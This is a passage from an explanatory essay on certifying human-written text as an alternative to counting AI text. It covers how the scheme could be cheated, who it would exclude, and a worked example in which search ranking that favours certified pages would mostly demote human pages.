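Certification has a practical advantage over counting AI text because honest writers would want to supply the evidence. It would need no cooperation from model providers, so it could work even if most AI text came from open-weight models. It also would not depend on stylistic differences that may fade as models improve. Developers could use certified text as cleaner training data.

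A signature can show which person or device submitted a text, but not who composed it. Someone can copy a chatbot's answer by hand and sign it. To make cheating harder, a certifier could ask for drafts or record keystrokes, which would reveal the author's deleted sentences and working habits. A credential could confirm that its holder is a real person without revealing their name, but that person could still sign text from a chatbot or rent the credential to a content farm.

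People without suitable devices or identity documents could have difficulty getting certified, and whistleblowers might avoid certification. The certifier would also need a rule for writers who use AI because they have a disability or are writing in a second language.

These gaps matter if search engines favour certified pages. Suppose people wrote 750 of 1,000 pages, AI wrote the other 250, and 300 of the human pages are certified. Then 450 of the 700 pages that lose visibility, nearly two thirds, are human writing. Almost everything published before the scheme began would be uncertified, including the pre-2022 web that researchers now use as their sample of human text.
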